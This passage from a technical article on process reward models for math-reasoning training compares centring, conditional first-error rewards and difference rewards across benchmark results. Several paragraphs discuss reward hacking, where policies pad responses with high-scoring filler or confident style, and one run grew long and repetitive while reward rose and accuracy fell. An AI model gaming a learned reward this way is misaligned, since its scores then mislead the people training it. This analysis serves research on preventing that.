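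The experiments fit this explanation. With eight attempts per question, the method averaged 35.6% on six benchmarks, against 32.2% without centring and 30.7% for outcome-only training. In a separate comparison with four attempts, centring correct and wrong responses on a single average gave 63.8% on 500 MATH problems, while centring only the wrong ones gave 74.1%. The results were less consistent for a 7B policy. The method led on three benchmarks, but an outcome-only run led on the other three, including AMC 2023, by 9 points.

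Centring still leaves some wrong responses with higher PRM scores than others. If a confident style raises a wrong response's score above the group's average, training still reinforces that style. When every attempt is wrong, the PRM alone determines the update. Because the process score is an average, high-scoring filler can also raise it.

### Tying each step to the final answer

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, changed what the PRM learns. Their conditional reward model predicts h_k, the probability that step k makes the solution go wrong, given that it was sound until then. The probability that the solution is still sound after step k is

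S_k = (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) … (1 − h_k),

and the reward for step k is

log(1 − h_k) = log S_k − log S_{k−1}.

The reward is thus the difference in a potential Φ = log S between successive steps. Since S_0 is 1, the rewards telescope to log S_K. If h is 0.05, 0.02, 0.50 and 0.05 over four steps, the rewards are about −0.05, −0.02, −0.69 and −0.05. They sum to about −0.82, which is log S_4, where S_4 is about 0.44.

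The paper derives this reward from the shaping theorem but sets the final potential to log S_K instead of zero. As with the implicit PRM, the policy therefore trains on a learned score for the finished response. The potential also differs from the chance of success. It starts at its maximum even for a question that the policy almost never solves, and it can only fall, so a step that makes progress receives no more reward than a harmless one.

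No step has a positive reward, so padding cannot raise the total. A filler step with h = 0.01 lowers it by 0.01. As with a minimum, this could favour leaving work out. The PRM's training partly guards against that. Besides teaching the PRM where each wrong solution fails, it pushes S_K up for solutions that reach the right answer and down for all others.

In the team's experiments, training on an ordinary PRM's scores produced long, repetitive responses and falling accuracy while the reward rose. Training on the conditional model's rewards did not cause these problems, even when no answers were checked.

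### Comparisons with difference rewards

Further tests by Zhang and colleagues compare scores with differences almost directly. All four policies below started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and were trained without an outcome reward. The last column gives average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

| What the scorer predicts | Reward for a step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Step correctness, ordinary PRM | Its score | 36.9 |
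| Step correctness, ordinary PRM | Logarithm of its score | 35.3 |
| First error, conditional model | 1 − h | 36.8 |
| First error, conditional model | log(1 − h) | 48.5 |

The last two rows use the same scorer. For every sound step, 1 − h gives a reward of almost 1, while log(1 − h), which is a difference, gives almost 0. Training with log(1 − h) scored 11.7 points higher, although 5 of those points came from the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. The logarithm of an ordinary PRM's score is also a difference, between successive logarithms of the running product of scores, but it did no better than the plain score, and the responses in that run became very short. In these experiments, the difference form helped only with a scorer that had learned to connect the steps to the outcome.

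Two papers also compare PURE with PRIME, whose token rewards are differences in a running total. Cheng and colleagues report an average of 53.3% for PURE with one tenth of answers checked and 48.9% for PRIME, but PRIME leads 46.7% to 46.0% when AMC 2023 is excluded. Zhang and colleagues report 46.7% for PURE with an outcome reward, 44.5% for PRIME, and 49.7% for their own method with an outcome reward. PRIME also retrains its PRM and learns from outcome labels alone, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of differencing.
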